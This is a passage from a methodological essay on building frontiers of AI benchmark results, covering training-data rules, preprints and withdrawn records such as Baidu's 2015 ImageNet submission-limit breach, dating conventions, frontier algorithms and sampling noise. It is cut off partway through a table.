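Data added 7.1 points to the Amsterdam team's score that year and the new method added 5.7, so more than half of the team's progress came from data. The frontier rose further because GoogLeNet scored 8.5 points above Amsterdam's best entry, but no comparable series of results shows how much of that lead depended on the extra images.

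The best system in the 2014 supplied-data track scored 37.2, so the supplied-data frontier rose by 14.6 points. The supplied-data rule excludes the classification images but not the larger detection set, which probably added three or four points. Anyone who wants to hold data constant has to treat the 2013 and 2014 training sets as different versions, even though the test images were the same.

### Choosing the rule

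A frontier limited to results that used only the supplied training data measures how much researchers could learn from a fixed set of examples. It's the right choice for a claim that algorithms improved faster after 2012, as long as the training set didn't change and strong older systems used it too. ILSVRC classification nearly meets both conditions, so this frontier should be the default there.

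A frontier that allows any training data measures what the field could do at a given date. It suits claims about capability, such as when speech recognition became good enough for dictation, because users don't care where the training data came from. It also gives credit to methods that make good use of large or unrelated datasets. However, it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more data, and it can favour whichever group could afford the most recordings or labels.

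Whichever frontier is used, judging a new method against an old one still requires a matched comparison, in which the same researchers train both on the same data. Microsoft's fall from 27.4 to 18.5 percent is strong evidence about deep networks, but 27.4 doesn't belong on a frontier if somebody had already done better under the same rule. The 0.1-point difference between 18.6 and 18.5 percent belongs on an any-data frontier but is weak evidence of which method was better.

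The dataset should therefore have separate columns for labelled training data, unlabelled data and pretraining data, with the name and size of each collection. Speech results need another column for the language model's training text. These columns let a builder check that a rule applies equally before and after the suspected break. As with model counts, a result with unclear training data is entered as "unknown" and stays off the supplied-data frontier.

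For PASCAL VOC, publishing both frontiers side by side makes sense because whether there is a break depends on which one is used. For Switchboard, the frontier with any training data should come first because the benchmark has no single official training set. A second line should show systems trained on roughly 300 hours of speech.

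## Deciding whether preprints and revised results count

A record can first appear in a preprint, change before a conference publishes the paper, and disappear if the authors withdraw it. On the 2010 ImageNet test, counting one preprint from AlexNet's team splits a single large improvement into two smaller ones.

### What reviewers and servers check

Peer reviewers judge whether a method is clear, the experiments suit the question and the conclusions follow, but they seldom rerun anything. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) argues that conference reviewing is too quick for replication and that journal reviewers often lack the time or the computing power, so conferences and journals both implicitly trust the numbers authors report.

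NeurIPS, the conference that published the AlexNet paper, surveyed its reviewers in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that reviewers answered 5,298 times that code had been supplied and 2,255 times (43 percent) that they had looked at it, which does not mean they ran it. The conference didn't expect reviewers to use the code to judge whether the work was sound. Volunteers later signed up to reproduce 173 of roughly 1,400 accepted papers.

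Acceptance also involves luck. In 2014 the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. Each group rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 77 percent. If only reviewed papers count, some records will depend on which reviewers a paper got, although authors can resubmit elsewhere.

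A competition server calculates a team's score by comparing its uploaded predictions with labels the team has never seen, so the team can't miscalculate the score itself. The score doesn't show how the team trained the system or whether the paper describes it correctly. The server also offers no protection once the labels are public, as they were for the 2010 test. AlexNet's 17.0 percent on that test is therefore the team's own calculation, while its 16.4 percent on the 2012 test comes from the organisers. Both figures appear in the same reviewed paper, but the second is much better supported.

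Rerunning old experiments is getting easier. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, reports that recent models have practically solved an earlier benchmark in which they rerun released code. Papers without working code are harder to reproduce. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) also describes how a script may recreate a table from numbers the authors saved earlier, without repeating any experiment. A builder who has an agent check an old record should make sure the agent computed the predictions again.

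### One jump or two in 2012

The dropout preprint, which AlexNet's designers and two colleagues posted on 3 July 2012, reported its ImageNet result as top-1 error, the share of images for which a system's single best guess is wrong. The records on the 2010 test are:

| Result | Date | Top-1 error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC group, competition winner | 2010 | 47.1% | |
| Xerox, Fisher vectors | 2011 | 45.7% | 1.4 points |
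| Dropout preprint | July 2012 | 42.4% | 3.3 points |
| AlexNet, final paper | late 2012 | 37.5% | 4.9 points |

Without the preprint, AlexNet lowers the error rate by 8.2 points, almost six times the previous improvement. With the preprint, that drop splits into two, and the larger is three and a half times that earlier improvement. The total drop for 2012 is the same either way, so a frontier with one point per year wouldn't change. But if the preprint counts, a method that judges each record separately would find a much smaller jump, and the first deep-learning record on this test would come about three months before AlexNet won the competition.

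There is little reason to doubt the 42.4 percent figure, even though nobody had reviewed it and the team had scored itself. The same researchers soon did better on the same images. The organisers then scored the team's 2012 entry on hidden labels, and its top-5 error was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's. That autumn result makes it plausible that the team had reached 42.4 percent in July.

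Two years later, *Dropout*, the reviewed paper on the method by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), listed AlexNet's 37.5 percent for this test but left out the 42.4 percent. That is sensible for authors who want to show their best result, but a builder who reads only reviewed papers will miss the intermediate result.

The abstract of the AlexNet paper on the conference's website adds a third number, an outdated top-5 error of 18.9 percent, alongside a top-1 error of 39.7 percent. This abstract probably describes an earlier network, because it lists 500,000 neurons, while the abstract of the 2017 reprint lists 650,000. Using fewer views of each image can't explain the 18.9 percent by itself, because the final network reached 18.3 percent with just one view.

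The 39.7 percent should go in the dataset as a superseded score and stay off the frontier, because it has no date of its own and the final paper replaced it. Counting it as a separate result would split the 2012 fall into three steps of 3.3, 2.7 and 2.2 points.

None of this affects the top-5 frontier, because the preprint's 42.4 percent is a top-1 error. The top-5 frontier still falls from 25.7 to 17.0 percent in one step. Someone who switches from top-5 to top-1 error may therefore find a smaller jump and attribute that to the metric, when it is due to the extra eligible result.

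### Baidu's withdrawn record

In January 2015, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese search company Baidu posted *Deep Image*, a preprint about an image recogniser trained on a purpose-built supercomputer. They first claimed a top-5 error of 5.98 percent on ImageNet, against 6.67 percent for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. By the third version, dated 12 May, the figure was 4.58 percent, and they wrote that they had obtained "the best results to date".

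Two days later the competition's organisers noticed irregularities on their test server, which allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May they posted a notice on ImageNet (2015) that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit. In a full statement posted there on 2 June, they named Baidu, whose team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

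The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months, because new entries could build on what it had learned from the extra tests. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to the preprint. VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* quotes the note. On 6 July the team withdrew the preprint, *Deep Image*, with a comment citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

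The January score is suspect as well as the May one, so neither should count. The first version appeared about seven weeks into the period the organisers described, and they didn't say how many of the 200 submissions came before it.

Peer review probably wouldn't have caught the problem. The server calculated the scores, so the arithmetic was presumably right, and reviewers can't see how many accounts a team has used.

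### Why repeated testing lowers the best error

Every test score includes some luck. Neil Lawrence explained the Baidu case in *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015) by pointing out that someone who is guessing will sometimes score higher if they take a test many times.

On ImageNet this effect is small. With 100,000 test images and a true error of about 4.6 percent, chance typically moves a score by 0.07 points. If a team submitted 200 equally good systems that made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would look about 0.18 points better than it was. With the 48 permitted submissions, the advantage would be about 0.15 points. Breaking the limit would therefore have added only about 0.03 points through luck, and less if the systems were similar.

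The greater danger is that a team uses its scores to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with the easier case, in which somebody fixes all k systems before seeing any score. The probability that at least one of the scores is wrong by more than ε on a test of n items is then at most

2k·exp(−2ε²n).

Because the margin ε appears in the exponential, increasing it slightly makes up for many more submissions. But this guarantee no longer holds when each new system depends on earlier scores. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can then grow with the square root of k, the number of submissions.

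As an extreme example, suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 200 sets of random answers. The best set will get about 51.4 percent right. If the team instead takes a majority vote among the 100 or so sets that scored above half, it will get about 53.2 percent, because each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. With 800 submissions, the best set gets only 51.6 percent, but the vote gets 56.3 percent. On new questions, all of these methods would get 50 percent.

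Nothing suggests that Baidu's team did anything this crude. But the organisers did raise concerns that the team could pick the best of many similar systems and could use test scores to choose which methods to develop. The resulting bias may have been slight, since Blum and Hardt found little sign of such bias in submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests. But nobody can calculate the bias in the 4.58 percent score from the published facts, so a builder has to exclude the score rather than correct it.

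Repeated scoring by a whole field can make a test less reliable in the same way, even if every team obeys the rules. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles for AI systems, whose organisers acknowledged that researchers had obtained about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. That is 100 scores per task, compared with one submission per 500 images by Baidu's team.

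### How an invalid record hides valid ones

An invalid record adds a wrong point to the frontier and raises the score that other results must beat to join it. In the table below, the three labs are invented and the other results are real.

| Date | System | Top-5 error | Record if Deep Image counts? | Record if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.67% | yes | yes |
| January 2015 | Deep Image, version 1 | 5.98% | yes | not eligible |
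| March 2015 | Lab A | 6.20% | no | yes |
| May 2015 | Deep Image, version 3 | 4.58% | yes | not eligible |
| August 2015 | Lab B | 5.00% | no | yes |
| December 2015 | Lab C | 4.00% | yes | yes |

If Deep Image counts, Labs A and B never appear on the frontier, and Lab C's improvement is 0.58 points instead of a full point. If a builder later deletes Deep Image from a finished list of records, only GoogLeNet and Lab C remain, and the frontier shows a false drop of 2.67 points in December 2015. The dataset therefore has to keep every eligible result, not just the records, so that the builder can recalculate the records after each exclusion.

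The real 4.58 percent result could have kept valid results off the frontier for months. The organisers announced the next competition's results on 10 December (ImageNet, 2015), almost seven months after the third version of the preprint appeared.

A withdrawn result should be excluded from the frontier entirely, even for the period when people believed it. If it counted until its withdrawal, the frontier would get worse in July 2015, but the best known result can't get worse over time. Someone studying what researchers believed at the time needs a separate series.

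Builders of a frontier can't rely on authors to withdraw bad results. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) cites a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05 percent among AI papers. Some retracted papers received up to eight times more citations after retraction. A withdrawn score can therefore remain in other papers' comparison tables, so builders should check the latest version of every paper that holds a record.

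### Three rules for preprints

A builder can count only reviewed papers, count all preprints, or count a preprint once somebody has published it, reproduced it or scored it on a server. The rules treat the two cases as follows:

| Rule | Dropout preprint, 42.4% | Deep Image, 4.58%, in mid-May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers only | excluded | excluded |
| All preprints | record | record |
| Preprints with later confirmation | depends on the wording | record, because a server had scored it |

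The first rule is easy to apply and would have excluded Deep Image, though only because nobody had reviewed it yet. It also excludes sound results that were never submitted for review. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) estimates that nearly a quarter of the computer science preprints posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017 never appeared in a reviewed venue. Some had failed peer review, but others were only meant to be posted online. The rule also needs an exception for competition results, since an entry can win without a paper.

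Counting all preprints gives the most complete frontier but the most errors. It also changes the frontier more after the break around 2012 than before it. Vision and speech researchers posted few preprints before then, so the extra results mostly come after the break, where they split jumps into smaller steps.

The third rule sounds like the best compromise, but it should specify whether the reviewed version of a paper has to contain the result. The dropout team published a reviewed paper on the method without the 42.4 percent, so that result counts only if publishing the paper is enough. Requiring the number is safer, since an author may have dropped it for good reason, but here it would exclude a result that is very likely correct. The rule should also accept confirmation by a server only if the team kept to the submission limit.

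The published version of a preprint can be hard to find because its title may have changed. In the same arXiv study, 65.7 percent of the preprints had appeared in a reviewed venue under the same title and 11.4 percent under a different one. A search by title would therefore miss about one in seven of the published papers.

Requiring later confirmation also affects old and recent years differently. A preprint from 2012 has had 14 years to be published or reproduced, while one from last month has had a few weeks. *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021) found that 32 percent of the papers on medRxiv, a medical preprint server, had been published within a year of its launch, and predicted that the share would rise as more papers went through review. A frontier limited to confirmed results will be missing recent records, so progress will seem to slow just before the data end. If the builder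 repeats the search two years later, the apparent slowdown will move forward by two years.

A fixed waiting period gives preprints from every year the same amount of time to be confirmed. The builder might require confirmation within 24 months of the preprint and end the frontier 24 months before the search, which leaves out the two most recent years. Confirmation rates can still differ between years, because reproducing a paper is easier when its authors release code. At NeurIPS, the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a recent decline in this share at top conferences.

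For a study of 2012, the sensible default is to count preprints unless you have a specific reason to distrust them, such as a withdrawal, a broken competition rule or an unexplained conflict between versions. Peer review is too weak a check on whether a number is right to justify excluding the July result. Comparing this frontier with a second one, limited to reviewed papers and competition scores, shows how much the choice affects the results.

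### Recording versions and who computed each score

Each version of a paper that reports a different score needs its own row. Otherwise a program may combine the date of the first version with the score in the latest, which for Deep Image would put the 4.58 percent in January 2015, four months early. If the authors improved their system, the new score is a new result with a later date. If they corrected a mistake, the new score replaces the old one from the start. (Which date to use when a preprint and a conference paper report the same score is a separate decision.)

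The dataset should also record who computed the score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposed standard format for AI test results, has a field for whether the developer, an independent party or the person contributing the data ran the evaluation. Results from competition servers need their own category, because the developer runs the system and the organisers only mark its answers.

With these fields, the results from 2012 and 2015 look like this:

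| Score | Version and date | Status | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.4% top-1 | Dropout preprint, 3 July 2012 | unreviewed; omitted from the 2014 paper | team, public labels |
| 39.7% top-1 | AlexNet abstract on the conference site, date unknown | superseded | team, public labels |
| 37.5% top-1 | AlexNet final paper, 2012 | reviewed | team, public labels |
| 5.98% top-5 | Deep Image version 1, 14 January 2015 | withdrawn 6 July 2015 | server, limit broken |
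| 4.58% top-5 | Deep Image version 3, 12 May 2015 | withdrawn 6 July 2015 | server, limit broken |

The status column also needs the date of the last check, because a preprint in good standing in early May 2015 had been withdrawn by July.

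## Assigning a date to each record

A record usually has several possible dates, and in a short series the choice can matter a lot. On the 2010 ImageNet test, the best top-5 error fell from 28.2 to 25.7 percent and then, with AlexNet, to 17.0 percent. Excess years are one measure of how far a record departs from the trend. They equal the years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years since the last record. If the builder dates the three results to 2010, 2011 and 2012, AlexNet has about 2.5 excess years. Dating them to the month reduces this to little more than one.

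### Five possible dates

| Date | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Submission deadline | when the team had to hand in its work |
| Release of results | when other people could learn the score |
| First preprint | when the authors chose to make the paper public |
| Conference | when the authors presented the work, usually after review |
| Journal | when an edited version appeared, sometimes years later |

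The next table gives these dates for AlexNet, for the deep network that Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft applied to telephone calls in 2011, and for ResNet, a very deep image network that won ILSVRC 2015. AlexNet has two columns because its 16.4 percent error on the 2012 test came from the competition and its 17.0 percent error on the 2010 test came from a paper.

| | AlexNet, 2012 test | AlexNet, 2010 test | Microsoft's speech network | ResNet |
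|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 30 September 2012 | 1 June 2012 | 31 March 2011 | 13 November 2015 |
| Release of results | 13 October 2012 | no competition | no competition | 10 December 2015 |
| First preprint | none | none | none | December 2015 |
| Conference paper | December 2012 | December 2012 | August 2011 | June 2016 |
| Journal | June 2017 | June 2017 | none | none |

The competition dates come from ImageNet (2012, 2015). For the AlexNet paper, NeurIPS's *NIPS 2012 Meeting Dates* (2012) gives the dates of both the deadline and the meeting. The *Call for Papers* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) does the same for Interspeech, where Microsoft's researchers presented their network.

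The gap between submission deadline and publication is shortest for competitions. AlexNet's competition score became public 13 days after the deadline, and ResNet's became public after 27 days. Papers take longer. The speech network's paper was presented at a conference five months after the deadline, and AlexNet's after six months. The AlexNet paper was reprinted in a journal four and a half years after the conference, so a frontier that used journal dates would place AlexNet after ResNet.

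A competition deadline shows that a system existed by that date, because a team can't change its entry afterwards. A paper's deadline is weaker evidence, since authors can revise their numbers before publication. The final AlexNet paper includes the 2012 runner-up's error, which even the competing teams didn't see until 8 October, four months after the paper was due. The paper's 17.0 percent error may therefore also be newer than the June deadline. The 18.9 percent in its outdated abstract is probably closer to the submitted result, so it is the better score to pair with the June date.

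### Dates that look right but aren't

The same score can appear in several papers. Microsoft's reduction in speech recognition error from 27.4 to 18.5 percent was new at Interspeech, which opened on 28 August 2011. Chang (2011) announced it for the company in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, and The Next Web covered the announcement on 29 August in *Microsoft to unveil a ‘breakthrough’ in speech recognition* (2011). *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) then repeated both numbers at another conference as background to new experiments. Yu and colleagues presented a summary under the original title at a machine learning conference that opened on 26 June 2012. A builder who found only the summary would date the record ten months late and place the break in speech right next to the one in images.

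Reference lists can mix conference and preprint dates. In their 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues cite GoogLeNet by its 2015 conference paper and ResNet by its 2015 preprint. But GoogLeNet won the 2014 competition, more than a year before ResNet's results came out. Using the years in that list would put both records in 2015, and a frontier with one point per year would omit GoogLeNet.

Some official dates are wrong. The news page for ImageNet's 2012 competition has an item dated 26 January 2012 that invites researchers to compare their own results with the competition entries, but ImageNet didn't announce the competition until May. The item sits between ones from December 2012 and March 2013, so the year should be 2013. The correct date matters because researchers could score new systems on the 2012 test from that day on, so a new result no longer had to share the competition's date.

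### How the growth of preprints shifts the dates

Using the earliest public date for every record may not treat old and new results equally, because researchers release their papers earlier than they used to. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer science conferences between 2007 and 2017, counting a match when the title was identical and at least one author's name was the same. The share with a match rose from under 1 percent in 2007 to 23 percent in 2017. By 2017 it was above 60 percent in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but almost zero in some other fields. In computer vision and language processing, the sharp rise began only in 2014.

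A paper on arXiv isn't necessarily a preprint, because many authors post only after a conference has accepted their work. Sutton and Gong therefore compared posting dates with the dates on which 17 conferences told authors their decisions. In 2017, 56 percent of the arXiv papers had gone online before the decision. Habits varied widely:

| Conference, 2017 | Field | On arXiv | Posted before the decision |
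|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | machine learning | 65% | 48% |
| EMNLP | language processing | 41% | 15% |
| ACL | language processing | 46% | 9% |
| SIGIR | information retrieval | 21% | 0% |

These shares are slight underestimates. All 25 matches that Sutton and Gong checked by hand were correct, but they estimate that their method found only about 94 percent of the papers that were on arXiv. More importantly, the study doesn't cover researchers' own web pages, where many posted papers before arXiv became popular. A paper from 2008 may have been public for months before its conference, with no record of when it was posted. Part of the shift towards earlier dates therefore comes from better record-keeping, and a builder can't correct for it by searching harder.

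Preprints typically appear several months before the conference. ResNet's appeared a little over six months before, and a paper posted on the day of the 2012 NeurIPS deadline would also have appeared six months before the meeting. Suppose that a field presents one record at a conference every June, and that the record error falls by exactly two points a year. Starting with the 2013 record, its researchers post preprints six months before each conference.

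| Error | Conference | First appearance | Months since last record, by first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | June 2010 | June 2010 | |
| 28% | June 2011 | June 2011 | 12 |
| 26% | June 2012 | June 2012 | 12 |
| 24% | June 2013 | December 2012 | 6 |
| 22% | June 2014 | December 2013 | 12 |
| 20% | June 2015 | December 2014 | 12 |

Dated by first appearance, the 24 percent result represents a year's progress in six months, which puts it half a year ahead of the trend. Progress then returns to two points a year, but the change in posting habits leaves all later results one point below the old trend, a small level shift that begins at the end of 2012.

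A gradual change in preprint timing would look more like a change in slope. If preprints appeared one month earlier each year for six years, records set a year apart would be dated 11 months apart, and progress would seem 9 percent faster over that period.

Over a decade, the drift in dates caused by preprints is far too small to create a large, lasting acceleration. If 48 percent of papers appear six months early, as they might have done at ICML in 2017, the average lead is 2.9 months. Taking that off a ten-year series makes progress look about 2.5 percent faster. Even if every recent record had a preprint and no early one did, the series would shrink by six months and progress would look about 5 percent faster. The drift can still distort the gap between two neighbouring records, which excess years depend on.

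In image recognition, the drift mainly affects the years after AlexNet, but research groups also differed in how they released results within a single year. Cireşan and colleagues posted their CIFAR-10 record in February 2012 and presented it that June, while AlexNet had no preprint. Dating by first appearance puts the CIFAR-10 result about eight months before the release of AlexNet's competition score, while dating by presentation puts it only about four months before AlexNet's workshop talk.

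### Years and months on the 2010 ImageNet test

The three results on this test have well-documented dates. ImageNet released the winner's 28.2 percent on 3 September 2010. Perronnin and Sanchez (2011) presented the 25.7 percent at a computer vision conference on 21–23 June 2011. Their abstract reports it as 74.3 percent accuracy, 2.5 points above the previous best. That previous best matches the 28.2 percent error rate from 2010, so they knew of no record in between. AlexNet's 17.0 percent appeared at the NeurIPS meeting of 3–8 December 2012, where the main sessions began on 4 December.

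AlexNet's improvement was 8.7 / 2.5 = 3.48 times the earlier one. If a is the number of years between the first two records and b the number between the last two, then

excess years = 3.48·a − b.

| Dates used | a | b | Excess years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole years | 1 | 1 | 3.48 − 1 = 2.5 |
| Months | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.61 − 1.5 = 1.1 |
| Days | 0.80 | 1.46 | 2.77 − 1.46 = 1.3 |

Dating results only by year makes the two gaps look equal, although the second was almost twice as long as the first. The earlier rate of progress then comes out as 2.5 points a year, compared with 3.3 when results are dated by month. Dating by year also understates the time before AlexNet's result, and both errors make the jump look larger.

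The date of the middle record matters most. Moving it a month later lengthens the first gap and shortens the second, which adds 3.48 + 1 = 4.48 months to the excess. Moving AlexNet a month later subtracts only one month. Because of this sensitivity to the middle date, rounding to months instead of using days changes the answer by about 0.2 years.

Using submission deadlines changes the result greatly. The 2010 competition entry moves only four days, from 3 September to 30 August, but the papers move by months. AlexNet's deadline was 1 June 2012. If the Fisher vector paper was due five months before its conference, as Interspeech papers were, its date becomes late January 2011. The first gap is then less than five months, the earlier rate doubles, and AlexNet has almost exactly zero excess years.

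Deadlines are arguably the better guide to when the systems existed, so a builder can't dismiss that zero as a mistake. But the zero depends on an assumed date for one paper and on a rate of progress calculated from a single step. The 8.7-point fall is the same whichever dates are used, and it is much stronger evidence of a jump than any estimate of excess years based on three records.

### Records known only to within a range

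For some records, the builder can find only a range of possible dates. AI Impacts used the latest date in the range. If its researchers knew only that some progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. This never puts an achievement on the frontier too early.

The rule gives a conservative estimate for the record with the uncertain date, because a later date allows more time for the progress it represents. But it can exaggerate how far the next record is ahead of the trend. Suppose we knew only that the 25.7 percent record was from 2011, and knew the other two dates exactly. If we dated that record 1 January, AlexNet would have −0.8 excess years, putting it behind the trend. If we dated it 31 December, as we would under AI Impacts' rule, AlexNet would have 3.7 excess years, almost three times the 1.3 that the actual dates give.

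For example, the 17.1 percent error of Microsoft's older, 2,000-hour recogniser on Switchboard's 2000 test has no date of its own. It can't be later than the deep network's 16.1 percent, because the same researchers compared the two. If the builder gives both results the latest possible date, they fall on the same day in 2011, and the frontier that allows any training data drops from 19.3 to 16.1 percent in one step. The deep network is then credited with the whole 3.2-point improvement, whereas any earlier date for the older system would credit that system with 2.2 points and the deep network with one.

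It is better to store the earliest and latest possible dates and calculate the result with both. When several records have uncertain dates, the largest excess comes from putting the first record as early as possible, the middle one as late as possible and the new one as early as possible. The opposite choices give the smallest excess. If only the years of the three ImageNet results were known, AlexNet's excess could be anywhere from −2.0 to 6.9 years. Whole-year dates give 2.5 years, but there is no reason to consider that more likely than nearby values.

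Clues in a paper can narrow the range. AlexNet's designers reported a worse score on the 2010 test in their dropout preprint of 3 July 2012, so they probably got their final result between then and December. Using the July date instead of the December one raises the excess from 1.3 to 1.7 years. This range is much narrower because the uncertainty is in the newest record rather than the middle one.

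### Using one kind of date throughout

For a study of 2012, the best default is the date on which the researchers first presented the result at a conference or workshop. Nearly every record from the period has one, and the growth of arXiv doesn't change it. It also works for competitions, because ILSVRC held a workshop soon after each set of results:

| Competition | Teams or public saw the results | Workshop |
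|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 September | 11 September |
| 2012 | 8 October | 12 October |
| 2015 | 10 December | 17 December |

With the 2010 workshop as the first date, AlexNet has 1.2 excess years on the 2010 test.

The wait before presentation varies, which distorts the intervals between presentation dates. ILSVRC teams presented their work a few weeks after the submission deadline, while papers were presented about half a year after theirs. The time between a competition record and a later paper then looks longer than the time between the two systems. This makes progress from 2010 to 2011 look slower and AlexNet's jump look larger, so the builder should repeat the calculation with submission deadlines where they are known.

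Conferences also put many results on the same date. Sutton and Gong note that researchers sometimes present follow-up work in the same session as the paper it builds on. If both papers set records when they first appeared, using presentation dates would merge the two records into one larger step. This mattered less in 2012, when preprints were rarer, but for a series that begins after about 2015, the date of first public appearance is usually the better choice.

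The builder should use the same kind of date for the whole series, because switching from conference dates to preprint dates in the middle would create the same false jump as in the invented example. If the series uses conference dates, the builder can make an exception for a record that never reached a conference by using its preprint date, labeling it as a preprint date, and checking whether the result changes with a date six months later.

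The dataset should have a column for each of the five dates and two more for the earliest and latest possible date. Each date should be as exact as the source allows. With these columns, it takes minutes to redraw the frontier by first appearance or by deadline. If a break stays the same size under every dating rule, the choice of rule isn't responsible for it.

Most indices of current AI capability use the model's release date. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and fits its trends to the models that were the best of their kind on release. Using data from 1 September 2026, it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

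Release dates suit these indices because one model may have dozens of scores that testers obtained at different times, and a single date keeps them together. A release date records when people could use a model, even if nobody had yet tested it fully. If companies start to hold finished models back for longer, release dates will fall further behind the dates when models were finished. Release dates also need checking. For example, Epoch AI's table lists a model called "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of 25 January 2024. The difference doesn't affect the frontier, because the model's score of 125.98 is just below the 126.19 of the GPT-4 version from March 2023.

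## Turning the table of results into a frontier

Once the table has a date, a score and notes on models and training data for every result, a short program can draw the frontier:

1. Remove every result that breaks an inclusion rule.
2. Sort the rest by date, and sort results with the same date from best to worst.
3. Mark the first result as a record and store its score as the running best.
4. Work down the list. Whenever a result is strictly better than the running best, mark it as a record and store its score instead.
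5. On every date without a new record, carry the running best forward.

### Ten results under two sets of rules

The ten results below are invented, and all are for the same unchanged test. All ten qualify under the looser rules, but only those from single models trained on the supplied data qualify under the stricter ones.

| Result | Date | Error | Models | Extra data | Frontier, looser rules | Frontier, stricter rules |
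|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2008 | 24.0% | 1 | no | 24.0%, record | 24.0%, record |
| B | June 2009 | 22.5% | 1 | no | 22.5%, record | 22.5%, record |
| C | November 2009 | 22.3% | 5 | no | 22.3%, record | 22.5% |
| D | June 2010 | 21.0% | 1 | yes | 21.0%, record | 22.5% |
| E | June 2011 | 20.6% | 4 | no | 20.6%, record | 22.5% |
| F | June 2011 | 21.9% | 1 | no | 20.6% | 21.9%, record |
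| G | December 2011 | 20.6% | 3 | no | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| H | October 2012 | 14.0% | 5 | no | 14.0%, record | 21.9% |
| I | October 2012 | 15.0% | 1 | no | 14.0% | 15.0%, record |
| J | June 2013 | 14.2% | 1 | no | 14.0% | 14.2%, record |

Only A and B are records under both sets of rules. The fall in error in October 2012 is about the same under both, at 6.6 points under the looser rules and 6.9 under the stricter ones. But from June 2008 to June 2011 the error fell by 1.1 points a year under the looser rules and 0.7 under the stricter ones. At those rates, the October 2012 fall represents 4.5 excess years under the looser rules and 8.5 under the stricter ones. Progress also stops after October 2012 under the looser rules, because J doesn't beat the ensemble H, but continues under the stricter ones.

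Sorting by date alone isn't enough, because some results share a date. H and I do, and if the program read I first, both would count as records under the looser rules. The fall of 6.6 points would then be split into one of 5.6 and one of 1.0. Recent models can cause the same problem. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and both beat every earlier model in Epoch AI's capability index, but only o1-mini belongs on the frontier because it scored 136.64 to o1-preview's 135.77.

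G matches E's score six months later, so it isn't a record. Before accepting a tie, the builder should look for scores reported to more decimal places. In ILSVRC 2014, for example, the list of teams gives both Microsoft and Andrew Howard an error of 8.1 percent, but the organisers' more detailed table gives 8.06 and 8.11.

### When an improvement is smaller than the noise

A test set is a sample, so a system's score on it differs slightly from its true error rate, the share it would get wrong in an endless supply of similar images. Call the true rate p. Each image adds an error of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). If mistakes on different images are independent, averaging over n images divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical gap between the measured and the true rate, is the square root of that:

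SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For AlexNet's supplied-data entry in 2012, p is about 0.1642 and n is 100,000, so the standard error is 0.117 percentage points. A 99.9 percent interval extends 3.29 standard errors each way, from 16.03 to 16.81 percent. The ILSVRC organisers got 16.04 to 16.80 by bootstrapping. They repeatedly sampled test images at random with replacement, rescored the entry on each sample, and discarded the most extreme scores at both ends after at least 20,000 rounds. The two methods agree to within 0.01 points, so a builder who has only a score and the number of test images can use the formula.

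Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also found that the formula matched bootstrapping on three classification tasks, although they retrained the model on each new sample. They warn that the true spread is wider if a system's mistakes are correlated.

Chance also affects training. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for most sources. A network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. The search for good training settings, which few papers repeat, caused about as much as the starting values. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement among published records on Papers with Code, and some of those records were probably not significant. The sampling error is therefore a lower bound on the uncertainty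 in a result. An improvement smaller than the sampling error is weak evidence of a better method, and even a larger one may be partly due to a lucky training run.

Two systems scored on the same images need a different calculation, because they share many mistakes. Yadav and Bottou's rule, applied earlier to MNIST, counts only the images that one system gets wrong and the other gets right. Papers rarely list these images. A builder who knows only the totals has to assume the worst case, in which the systems share no mistakes at all. If the old system makes e₁ errors and the new one e₂, the new one is then reliably better when

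e₁ − e₂ ≥ 1.7·√(e₁ + e₂).

For two systems with error rates near 16 percent on ILSVRC's 100,000 images, the rule requires an improvement of about 0.3 percentage points. The winner's error fell by more than four points in both 2013 and 2014, so sampling error hardly matters there. On MNIST, a drop from 39 errors to 35 falls short, because the rule requires a drop of about 15.

It might seem sensible to accept only records that pass this rule. On MNIST, doing so would create a false break:

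| Date | Errors | Every improvement counts | Only improvements larger than the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
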